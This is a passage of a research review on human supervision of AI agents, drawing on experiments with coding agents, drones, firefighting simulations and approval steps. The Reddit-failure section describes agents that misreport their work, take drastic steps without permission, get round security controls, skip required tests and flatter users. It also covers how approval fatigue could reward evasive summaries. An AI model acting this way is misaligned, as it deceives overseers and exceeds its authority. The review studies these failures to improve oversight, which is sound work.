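|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (F1) | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Share of errors caught | −0.4 | +1.5 | −7.1 |
| Asked for further review | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
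| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

Across all managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on the chart, the accuracy score fell from 44 to about 37, and the share requesting further review rose from 50% to 72%. These managers also assigned themselves about 42 of the 100 points instead of 51.

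Public accounts of the experiment often leave out that these effects appeared only in a subgroup. Fortune (2026) and *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), by BCG, the consulting firm whose research institute helped run the study, both reported the effects as if they applied to everyone. BCG also reports 18% fewer errors found, not 16%. The 16% is the drop in the F1 score. The share of errors caught fell by 7.1 points from 37%, or about 19%, so BCG may have used that share, perhaps from a slightly different version of the analysis.

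The results come from a March 2026 draft that the researchers marked as preliminary. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, a version with a new subtitle and the same 16% figure appeared in July. The draft dates the study to January 2025, but this must be a mistake. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the trial's public registration, dates the experiment to 9 to 16 January 2026, and the university's ethics board approved it only in December 2025.

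### What the subgroup result can show

Because Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, comparing them among managers whose organisations had AI agents on the chart is still a fair test of whether the label affected those managers. But the organisations chose whether to put agents on the chart, so the experiment can't establish that having them there was why the label had an effect. The organisations that did so were more often very large, for example, and their managers were less often executives. Wiles and colleagues tested whether company size, the technology industry or daily use of AI produced the same pattern, and none did, but something they didn't test could still explain it.

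The subgroup was also small. If 23% of the managers with accuracy scores came from such organisations, only about 55 managers in it saw each label. The label's effect on accuracy differed by 8.4 points between the two kinds of organisation, but the 95% interval, calculated from the reported standard error, is wide, at about 1 to 16 points. For responsibility assigned to oneself, the difference was 9.8 points and the interval just includes zero. The evidence is strongest for requests for further review, where the difference was 25 points, with an interval of about 8 to 42.

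Researchers who compare enough subgroups will find some differences by chance, so it matters whether Wiles and colleagues chose this comparison in advance. They give a theoretical reason for it, that the label should matter most where people find it credible. However, the public part of Bedard's registration doesn't mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is not public.

The introductions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had drafted the documents themselves with a tool they had only recently started using. Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had drafted them and had been on their team for six months. A manager might trust an assistant more after six months, and feel less responsible for a draft that someone else wrote. Length of service alone is an unlikely explanation, because Alex, the human, had been on the team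 just as long and the label "human employee" did not lower accuracy. However, managers may interpret length of service differently for software.

The comparison with Alex has also caused some confusion. Krass writes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, a summary for an MIT research initiative, that managers checked most carefully when they thought a human had done the work. But in the full sample, the accuracy scores for the human and the tool were nearly identical.

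### Did managers check less because they felt less responsible?

In the subgroup, the AI employee label lowered both the responsibility managers assigned to themselves and the accuracy of their checking, as people who worry about delegation would expect. But one effect may not have caused the other. HCAMag's article suggests, for instance, that managers assume their organisation wouldn't have assigned them a bad AI employee. A manager who assumes this expects fewer errors and has less reason to look for them, however responsible they feel.

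Managers also divided the responsibility only after the review. Those who knew they had rushed through the budgets had a motive to assign more responsibility to ALEX-3, so weaker checking could have caused the shift in responsibility, rather than the shift causing weaker checking.

Among managers at smaller companies in the same experiment, the AI employee label reduced the responsibility assigned to the manager by about 6 points and increased the AI system's by a similar amount, while accuracy stayed the same. This suggests that responsibility can shift without a loss of accuracy, but it is another subgroup result, and the shift away from the manager is only weakly supported.

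The extra requests for review are also hard to interpret. Wiles told HCAMag that managers are "just kind of kicking it down the road". But managers in the subgroup who saw the AI employee label caught only about 30% of the errors on average, so most of them probably stood to gain tickets by asking for help. In this subgroup, managers' choices about asking for help also matched their performance more often with the label, by about 17 points. Many of them may have realised that they had reviewed poorly and sensibly asked a colleague to look again, although a more careful first review would have been better.

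To find out whether feeling responsible improves checking, researchers would need to make some managers more responsible than others for ALEX-3's work, keep the label the same for both groups, and compare how many errors each group catches.

### Faults that pass the tests

ALEX-3 existed only in the instructions, so the managers never worked with it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had people supervise a working coding agent. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. Some had done so deliberately. One said the problem was discipline, not awareness. Another said that when very busy, they might not notice that they had stopped thinking. A third was jolted when an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

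In the main experiment, 36 people used the agent to write short functions in Python. Each completed six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version was correct in one task, silently faulty in another and visibly faulty in the third. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They also had to run built-in tests and could not move on until the code passed. The researchers told them these tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code was correct.

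Visible faults made the tests fail and triggered a comment that explained the problem. Participants readily identified these faults, as they had to in order to finish the task. Silent faults passed the tests. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. A charge of 50 followed by a refund of 50 should give a total of zero, but the faulty code would give 50. Trying this example would expose the fault, but trying a cancelled charge would not, because the code handled cancellations correctly.

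Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had a result. The rate varied from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the average is a poor guide to how often people would miss faults in other work. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high after a miss as after a success (4.12 versus 4.30 in the first round and 3.94 versus 4.22 in the second).

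That confidence was badly misplaced. All of the agent's first versions without visible faults passed the tests, but half of them had silent faults. Participants didn't know the failure rate, and few people would expect an agent to fail that often. They saw the true results of their first three tasks before starting the second round, but remained about as confident as before.

### Why confident people missed the faults

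Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt to check a silently faulty function got.

| Step reached | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) | Total (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required tests | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 11 | 19 | 30 |
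| Fixed it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more faults without going through every step, which brings the total to 28.)

Nearly all participants made some extra effort. Most failures came at the next step, because many participants reran a supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. Such checks are unlikely to expose a fault that the agent and the built-in tests have already missed. In another five tasks, participants had evidence of the fault but did not recognise what it meant.

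As the checking formula implies, feeling responsible doesn't help if the check can't catch the error. Feeling more responsible might lead the finance manager to reread an invoice, but she may still not notice that the account number is wrong if she doesn't know that the supplier changed its bank details last month.

Confidence makes the problem worse, because someone who thinks the work is correct has no reason to look for a better check. One participant said that when their own tests and the built-in tests both passed, they assumed the code was right. But another noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code treated capital and small letters alike. When they tested this themselves, the code failed.

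Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. The number of faults people fixed had no detectable relationship with how often they used agents for multi-step work, so practice at delegating may not teach people to check an agent's work.

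Motivation still mattered to some participants. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the stakes had been high. After seeing how they had done in the first round, participants fixed 51% of faults in the second, up from 28%. They were no more likely to make an extra check, but they were much better at recognising a fault. The feedback may have taught them what to look for or made them more suspicious, and practice could also explain some of the improvement. The study had no group without feedback, so it can't separate these explanations.

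### Can anyone see whether a supervisor is paying attention?

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' typing, mouse movements, gaze and heart rate to look for signs that they were checking well. An employer might hope to use such signs to tell when supervisors have missed something, if supervisors can't tell this from their own confidence.

The gaze data didn't reliably distinguish fixed faults from missed ones. Across all participants, those who fixed a fault rested their eyes on fewer points per minute than those who missed one. But the 16 people who fixed one silent fault and missed another rested their eyes on more points per minute when they fixed the fault. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish fixes from misses either.

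Pauses in typing were more informative. Participants were not typing for 62% of the time when they fixed a fault and 43% when they missed it. They were probably reading or thinking during these pauses. They also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the fault, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. That difference overstates how much longer they checked, because it includes the time spent repairing the code. If an employer rewarded long pauses, supervisors would soon pause for longer, whether or not they were thinking.

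Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked indicated success better than their confidence did, but only when comparing the same person's ratings across tasks. The 16 people with one success and one miss rated their thoroughness almost one point higher, out of five, on the task where they succeeded. Differences between people were less informative because one person's 4 may be another's 3. Participants also gave these ratings after the task, when anyone who had found and fixed a fault had good reason to feel thorough.

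A visible failure might make people more alert, but the evidence is thin. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly renews people's attention and that a single success undoes the effect. However, the 1 of 11 result comes from only six people, and participants fixed about 40% of silent faults whether these came before or after a visible one. If visible failures made people much more alert, the rate should have been higher afterwards.

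These findings limit what companies can learn about supervision from usage records. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. The analysis found that users delegated a task in 39% of interactions in August 2025, up from 27% in January. These figures measure how much people delegate, not how well they supervise. Counts of approvals and interruptions would be more relevant, but they also measure activity, and active supervisors can still leave faults unfixed. In the programming experiment, participants did more than the required test in 92% of the silently faulty tasks but fixed the fault in only 39%.

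### The failures users report

Studies with planted errors measure how well people check, but not which failures they have to watch for in ordinary use. Mittal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about agents, written in eight communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to help find 6,623 descriptions of an agent carrying out a task in a way its user did not expect, and sorted these into 23 types in seven groups.

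| Group | Share of reports | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | 29.0% | The agent runs on without making progress |
| Ignoring instructions or plans | 26.8% | The agent departs from a plan the user approved |
| False accounts of the work | 17.3% | The agent reports updating a file that it never changed |
| Wrong limits on its own authority | 15.7% | The agent takes a drastic step without asking |
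| Poor conduct towards the user | 6.8% | The agent agrees with the user against the evidence |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names and bookings |
| Passing a check but missing its purpose | 1.9% | The agent skips the tests it should make the code pass |

These shares describe what people post about, not how often agents fail. Coding communities dominate the sample, and people are more likely to write about dramatic failures. But the reports show that a supervisor's job goes beyond checking results. An agent that produces the right file may still have run up a large bill or changed other files along the way.

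False accounts are a particular problem for oversight because many supervisors rely on the agent's own summary. In one post, the agent reported that it had updated 15 files when it had updated 14. A user could not detect this error from the summary alone, just as the programmers learned little by asking the agent to check its own code.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, mostly software engineers and researchers, who each read scenarios about five of the 23 types of failure. The more severe users considered a type, the harder they expected it to be to notice (severity and ease of noticing had a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types). The clearest example of a severe failure was getting round security controls, which users expected to be hard to spot.

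Part of the correlation between how severe a failure is and how hard it is to notice may come from inexperience. Users who had never experienced a type of failure rated it as more severe and harder to notice than did users who had experienced it. Types that few users had experienced would therefore tend to be rated as severe and hard to notice, even if they were neither. Users may also have encountered these failures without noticing them. Only 5 of 17 users said they had experienced an agent getting round security controls, while 15 said they had experienced one agreeing with them too readily, which anyone can see in its replies.

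Users' memories are an even poorer guide to what goes wrong. Mittal and colleagues asked participants, before they read any scenarios, to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only half described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. A company that asks its supervisors what their agents get wrong will probably hear about only a few of the problems.

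### The work of supervising

*Babysitting AI Agents* takes its name from a post in which a user complained that watching over an agent made the job take several times longer than doing it alone. One surveyed user found that an agent had changed more than the task required, so they compared the old and new code, discarded the agent's changes and made the correction by hand. After that, they reviewed every change themselves instead of trusting the agent's summary.

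That user rated the failure as only slightly serious and said they were somewhat likely to delegate again. Many people may accept this extra work as a normal part of using agents. The invoice example left out the work of correcting errors. With real agents, correcting errors could easily take more work than checking for them, and that work falls on the person who finds the error. This gives supervisors a reason not to check too closely.

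Reddit users complained much more often about agents that did too much than about agents that asked too often. Of the reports, 7.5% were about work outside the task, another 4.2% were about drastic steps taken without permission, and 1.2% were about unnecessary questions. A needless question is a small annoyance that few would bother to post about, so these figures don't show that people would welcome more confirmation requests.

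Users changed how they supervised an agent depending on how it had failed. After an agent overstepped its authority, they tended to restrict what it could do without asking. After an agent gave a false account, they checked more of the work by hand. The most common long-term response overall was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the measures users described. This takes less effort than checking every result, but it works only if the agent follows the new instructions. Ignoring explicit instructions was the second most common type of failure in the Reddit reports.

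## Giving the supervisor real decisions to make

According to the collective effort model, people work harder when their performance affects the outcome, so one remedy for careless supervision is to leave the supervisor some decisions that matter. Among Tkiouat's drivers, those who regularly had to take control stayed more attentive than those who only watched, which gives some reason for optimism about this remedy. An agent can narrow the options and let the supervisor pick one, or settle routine matters itself and pass on the important ones.

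### A drone about to crash

In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, 274 people watched ten 40-second flights by a simulated delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each flight, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as strong wind or a broken camera. Ten seconds later, the screen showed six actions, such as flying higher or landing at once, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the participant's group, a simulated decision aid left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable and greyed out any others.

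In each of the first nine flights, exactly one action saved the drone, and the aid never removed that action. Participants with one selectable action therefore only had to click on it. In the tenth flight, the drone crashed whatever participants did, so that everyone had a crash to judge. They then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

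People with only one available action felt less responsible than each of the groups with two, four or six actions, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. People with one action also felt they had done less to cause the crash. That seems fair, because in the ResQu model someone who can only confirm a machine's choice has a causal share close to zero.

Accuracy showed the same split. People with one action almost always saved the drone in the first nine flights. The other groups did clearly worse, with no significant differences between them overall. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), a fuller report of the same experiment, includes a statistical model that lets us estimate accuracy at the start. On the first flight, about 48% of those with two actions chose correctly, no better than guessing, compared with about a third of those with six.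 By the ninth flight, both figures were around 60%.

### Safety or responsibility

These results create a dilemma for organisations, which put a person in charge of a drone partly to prevent accidents and partly so that someone is responsible if one happens. Removing every unsafe action helps prevent accidents, but it leaves the person as at most a scapegoat. Faas and colleagues think such jobs are realistic, because the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and an employer might comply by hiring someone to confirm what the system recommends. They question whether the law should require oversight that adds nothing to safety and leaves nobody genuinely responsible.

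They also suggest a compromise in which designers remove the bad options but leave a meaningful choice. The experiment only partly supports this. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six, but they weren't clearly more accurate.

Having only one action also affected how people saw the work, and the effect grew during the experiment. After the first flight, people with one action rated their autonomy about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than people with six did, and after the tenth, almost a full point lower. The gap in how meaningful they found the work grew from 0.3 to 0.9 points. Enjoyment of the task, which the researchers used to measure motivation, did not differ significantly between the groups. Ten flights may be too few for a difference in enjoyment to appear, and the prediction that bored supervisors will eventually stop trying remains untested.

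Among people who had more than one action to choose from, those who felt more autonomous were also more accurate, by about five percentage points for each point on the autonomy scale. This doesn't establish that autonomy improves decisions, because success at saving drones may have made people feel more in control.

The biggest limitation is that the aid never made a mistake, so the design itself produced the gain in accuracy from having one action. That gain would shrink with every mistake the aid made. If an aid left only the wrong action in 10% of emergencies, the drone would crash in each of them and the supervisor could not prevent it. The drone also signalled every emergency, so the experiment tested how people decide, not whether they notice that something is wrong.

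It is also unclear whether people with one action, who felt less responsible, shifted responsibility to the AI system or simply felt that there was less of it overall. According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, judgements of the system and its developer did not differ between groups. The results match this for the developer, but they include a significant difference in judgements of the system between people with one action and people with six (p < 0.02). The description doesn't make clear which group held the system more responsible.

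### When the agent can be wrong

Narrowing people's choices looks more promising in an experiment with an imperfect agent. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which a wildfire spreads across a forest of 100 squares. On each turn, the player picks one burning square to put out. An agent trained on the game scores every burning square, and the player may choose only squares that score close enough to the best one. The researchers varied this cutoff to give players anything from almost no choice to a completely free one.

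People did best when the agent let them choose only from squares that scored within about a tenth of the full range from the top. On a measure based on how much forest burned, they did about 30% better than people choosing freely and about 2% better than the agent alone. So people slightly improved on an agent that was much better at the game than they were, without having to work out when to trust it.

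The 2% gain is small, and the researchers tried dozens of settings and reported the best, which tends to overstate the gain. They also didn't ask players how responsible they felt. But the experiment shows that an agent can restrict people's choices and still benefit from their judgement. The drone experiment couldn't have shown this because its aid was perfect, which left people nothing to improve.

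### An agent that hands over moral decisions

Passing whole decisions to the supervisor requires a way to choose which ones. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) describes agents that choose by moral sensitivity, which is roughly how much is at stake for people's welfare, rights and values. As the agents search a simulated burning building for victims, someone has to decide, for example, whether to put out a fire before evacuating a room, or whether to send firefighters in for a badly injured victim.

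To predict sensitivity, the researchers asked expert firefighters which features of a situation matter most. They then had 54 people rate situations from 0 (not morally sensitive) to 6 (extremely), and fitted a formula for each of four kinds of decision. For sending firefighters in to rescue someone, the formula is

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

M is the predicted sensitivity and R is the number of minutes before the building is likely to collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 if above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. With 40 minutes left, a temperature above the threshold and a victim far from the source, M is 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47.

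If M is higher than a threshold, the supervisor decides. Otherwise, the agent does. To set the threshold, the researchers asked the same 54 people how comfortable they would be if an agent made each decision. Discomfort began to outweigh comfort at a sensitivity of about 4.2. The researchers then built one agent with a threshold of 3.5 and a more autonomous one with a threshold of 5.0. In the example, only the first agent would hand the rescue decision to the supervisor.

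For each decision, the agent shows the situation, the options, the predicted sensitivity and who will decide. The supervisor can take over any decision the agent has kept, or hand one back to the agent.

### What supervisors did with the power to reassign

Seventy-two people, mostly young and highly educated, each supervised both agents for up to 15 minutes. In the table, trust is scored from 0 to 7.

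| | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions handed to the supervisor | 71% | 19% |
| Trust in the agent's ability | 5.92 | 5.65 |
| Trust in the agent's morality | 5.81 | 5.44 |
| Control score | 51% | 47% |

Participants found the less autonomous agent more ethical and sincere, agreed more with how it divided the decisions, and overrode it less often. Their trust in the two agents' ability did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Most participants rescued every victim with either agent, so the experiment provides no evidence that leaving more decisions to people improved the results.

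The control score is harder to interpret. It is each person's lowest score, after rescaling, on five measures: how much control they experienced, how well they knew the situation, how well they understood the agent, whether they intervened appropriately, and how responsible they held themselves and the agent for bad outcomes. Verhagen and colleagues don't report the responsibility ratings for each agent, so we don't know whether people felt more responsible when they made more of the decisions.

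They did not measure workload separately either. Their closest measure was the rating of experienced control, which included questions about time pressure and keeping an overview. This rating was the weakest of the five measures in 26% of cases with the less autonomous agent and in 12% with the more autonomous one. Making more decisions was probably more demanding.

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer being more involved to having a more autonomous agent. But only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference between the agents, although one handed over nearly four times as large a share of the decisions as the other. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the other and five had no preference. The participants' behaviour and trust ratings also support the conclusion, but the stated preference is not strong evidence for it, because fewer than a third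 of all participants expressed it.

### Explaining what could happen

The researchers also varied the agents' explanations. One group of participants saw only the basic display. A second also saw how much each feature, such as temperature, had contributed to the predicted sensitivity. A third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

People who saw possible consequences took more decisions back from the agent. With the more autonomous agent, they did this more and more often as sensitivity rose above 4.1, while the other two groups did not. But the overall link between explanation and behaviour was weak (Cramér's V of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1), and explanations had no significant effect on trust or the control score.

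People certainly took on more decisions, which Verhagen and colleagues describe as taking on greater moral responsibility. Evidence about why comes from interviews with 22 participants. Those who had seen consequences gave human control and responsibility as a reason for taking a decision back five times, those who had seen the features' contributions four times, and those with the basic display never. These very small numbers suggest that either explanation might bring responsibility to mind. The list of consequences may also have worked by making the risks more vivid or the agent seem less trustworthy.

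The researchers wrote the consequences in advance, for a game they had designed. An agent in a real workplace would have to predict the consequences, and it might leave out the one that should have worried the supervisor. The amount of detail in an explanation may matter less. In a bachelor's thesis from the same university, *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time*, Ibanez (2024) tested a similar agent on 40 students. Explanations that became more abstract as the students gained experience made no significant difference to supervision or trust, though a study of that size could easily miss a modest effect.

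### The agent still decides what counts as sensitive

An agent can hand over sensitive decisions only if it recognises them. The rescue formula includes three features of the situation. It has no term for a child among the victims or a firefighter who is already exhausted, so neither would make the agent more likely to hand over the decision.

Supervisors can take decisions back, which is supposed to cover such gaps. By the researchers' standard, participants with the more autonomous agent should have taken back the decisions between 4.2 and 5.0. On average, they took back only 27% of them, even though the agent displayed its prediction every time. If an agent badly underestimates how sensitive a decision is, the low prediction it displays gives the supervisor even less reason to step in.

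In Verhagen's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, which also includes the firefighting experiment, five experts on human control of machines discussed who is responsible when the agent misjudges a decision and the supervisor misses it. They agreed that a supervisor who misses a decision because of overload does not have meaningful control. One described this as "operator capacity being lower than their responsibility". If the supervisor didn't realise that the decision was sensitive, the experts wanted to know why. One argued that someone who could not have known should not be held responsible, which raises the question of whether the designer should be.

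Two of the experts thought it was more important for supervisors to intervene when needed than to avoid unnecessary interventions. By that measure, 27% is a poor result. The experts also cautioned against judging control by a single outcome, since a person in full control can still make a bad decision.

The person may also get the hardest cases with the least preparation. If the temperature is above the safety threshold and the victim is far from the source, the more autonomous agent hands over a rescue decision only when the building has less than about 29 minutes left, compared with about 59 minutes for the other agent. A supervisor who has made few decisions until then has had less practice and may not know what the agent has been doing. The control scores offer some support for this, since the most common weak point was understanding the agent (39% of cases). But nobody has tested whether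 people make worse decisions when an agent has handled all the easy ones. An employer could have the agent hand over some routine cases to keep supervisors in practice, though this would save less time.

In the invoice example, much depends on which invoices the agent selects. Suppose again that five of 100 invoices are wrong. The agent sends the finance manager the ten it rates most doubtful, and the manager checks those carefully and pays the rest.

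| Wrong invoices among the ten | Errors caught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1,780 euros |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1,220 euros |
| 5 | 3.5 | 660 euros |

Checking all 100 invoices costs 1,200 euros in total, including the losses from errors she misses. If three of the five wrong invoices are among the ten doubtful ones, checking only those ten achieves nearly the same result with a tenth of the work. She also has more reason to check them, because each check saves 84 euros on average and is worth her time even if she treats only about 7% of the loss as her own. But the other 90 invoices still include two wrong ones, and checking one of these 90 saves about 6.20 euros on average and costs 6. She would have to treat almost the whole loss as her own to bother, so passing on the doubtful cases practically ends supervision of the rest.

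### Real and token choices

A choice is meaningful if the options lead to different results, the supervisor has the time and information to tell which is better, and the system acts on the answer. A token choice lacks at least one of these. In the drone experiment, people with only one selectable action could refuse it, but then the drone would crash. They refused in only about 3% of decisions. A manager who is asked to approve a summary of contracts she has never seen can't tell whether approving or refusing is better, even though the results could be very different.

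Faas and colleagues warn that designers might give supervisors token choices to make them feel autonomous. In the 2026 paper, participants rated their last flight, in which nobody had a meaningful choice because every action led to a crash. People with two or more actions still felt more responsible than people with one, presumably because they thought another action might have worked. This suggests that people can feel responsible without a meaningful choice, contrary to the paper's argument that participants felt responsible only when they had one.

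A supervisor's feeling of responsibility is therefore poor evidence that her choices are real. An employer could easily design an interface with several plausible buttons that all lead to the same result, and the supervisor pressing them might accept the blame for something she couldn't prevent. Participants had made nine choices that did matter before the tenth flight, whereas someone given only token choices would probably notice eventually.

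## Named owners, accountability and approval steps

Without changing the agent, an employer can also name the finance manager as the owner of all payments, so that she has to explain any mistake to an auditor, or require the agent to get her approval before each payment. Both measures are easy to introduce, and both assume that people check a result more closely when they are named as responsible for it.

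### When having to explain helps

A person who expects to justify a decision has a reason to look for its weak points before anyone else does. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) describes experiments from the 1980s in which people who expected to justify their judgements gave less weight to whatever they had learned first and processed information more thoroughly and self-critically.

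People who have to explain a decision can instead work on the explanation and neglect the decision. In one of these experiments, people expected to defend their opinion to someone who disagreed. Some thought about the question in a more complex way, but others shifted their opinion, which can be a way to avoid an argument without thinking about who is right.

Wilkins cites a 1999 review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know their audience. A manager who learns only after a payment that she must explain it can defend the decision but no longer improve it. If she knows that the auditor only looks for a completed checklist, she may complete the checklist and do nothing more. Employers will find it hard to keep the audience unknown, because people at work usually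 know who will question them.

### Students and pilots with an automated monitor

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied whether accountability also makes people check a machine. They looked at automation bias, which means using automated cues instead of looking for information oneself. It leads to omission errors, when people miss a problem the machine didn't report, and commission errors, when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine.

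In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka describes the group's experiments with students. In one, 80 students flew simulated flights in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

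On average, students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.2. Students with the aid also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although correct information was on the same screen. They still responded correctly to more events overall (89 of 100, compared with 84).

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made students accountable for different aspects of their performance on a task of this kind. The students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they had to answer for narrower parts of the job. An employer who holds the finance manager accountable for clearing the queue by Friday may therefore get faster approvals without any more checking. Asking about wrong payments is more likely to lead to careful checks.

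Results were less clear for professional pilots, whom the group studied in the same period. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) report that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights with modern cockpit automation. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

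This is some of the most direct evidence that feeling accountable goes together with better checking. But it is only a correlation, which the researchers found after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The pilots may also have already felt accountable because of their jobs, which would leave little for an experimenter to add.

### Accountability or a reminder?

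Accountability seems most useful when the machine is often wrong. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but not if the experimenters had made them accountable.

Wilkins tested whether accountability works without an authority figure present. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and Wilkins told the other half that he wasn't collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in both players' scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. People may therefore change their behaviour without reporting a change in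 how accountable they feel. However, the groups differed on only three of the 11 measures, and people who think nobody is collecting data may not take a game seriously.

Simply telling people that they are responsible looks much weaker. In the hiring experiment in *Check the box!*, the researchers told one group that the system could make errors, told another that they were responsible for the decision, and gave a third neither message. The table shows how long each group spent on three levels of information about the candidates in the first task.

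| | Neither message | Told they were responsible | Warned of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second level | 234 seconds | 207 seconds | 121 seconds |
| Second level, details | 48 seconds | 55 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Third level | 27 seconds | 24 seconds | 36 seconds |

The reminder of responsibility made little difference. It added seven seconds to the time people spent on the detail pages, while times within each group typically varied by more than a minute. The warning seems to have drawn people towards the details, although they spent less time in total. In the checking formula, a warning raises the supervisor's estimate of the error rate, while a reminder can only raise the share of the loss she treats as her own.

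None of these experiments followed people for months. Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, which matters for a manager who approves payments every working day.

### An email without a preview

Approval steps at least prompt people to pay attention while they can still prevent harm, and people say they want them. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, the software behind the Matplotlib agent, for five everyday tasks. One task was to draft and send an email to a professor from a test account. The agent sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest aspect of that task.

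On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. The lowest rating was for checking which version of an assignment to hand in, although the researchers had designed that task to have the highest stakes. The agent only identified the file, so the students could look at it before doing anything. The email affected other people, and nobody could undo it. Because the two tasks differed in both respects, the study can't establish whether irreversibility or the effect on other people mattered more.

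Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent did something the user would not have authorised, even if the agent did it well. The email does not fit this definition neatly, because the task was to send it. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it, but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". The students also rated the agent's success lower for the email (3.70) than for any other task (4.30 or more), so some of the regret may have been about quality.

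A supervisor has good reasons to want a final look. She often doesn't know exactly what she wants to say until she sees a draft, and the same student mentioned wanting to add or remove some context. An approval step also lets her stop, and keeping that option requires almost nothing of her until she uses it. The students wanted the agent to ask before sending the email, but that doesn't mean they wanted to spend more time watching it. Their ratings of how much supervision the agent needed did not differ significantly between tasks.

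### Approving without reading

The students missed a confirmation for one email. Someone who uses an agent all day may see dozens of requests, nearly all of them harmless. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call the result "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to the requests they approve. People can want an approval step and still click through it, because they value being able to stop a bad action more than reading any particular request.

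Mitchell and colleagues warn that approvals can also make the agent worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, a tired supervisor would reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next approval less careful. The mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine a research group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Reviewing every action would defeat the agent's purpose, because she would again be making each decision herself. They propose that she do more of her supervising beforehand, by setting rules and values and specifying when the agent must ask her. Afterwards, she would inspect the logs and revise the rules.

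*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also proposes stricter controls on irreversible actions. It classes sending an external email as irreversible and drafting one as reversible, which is close to where the students wanted the agent to stop.

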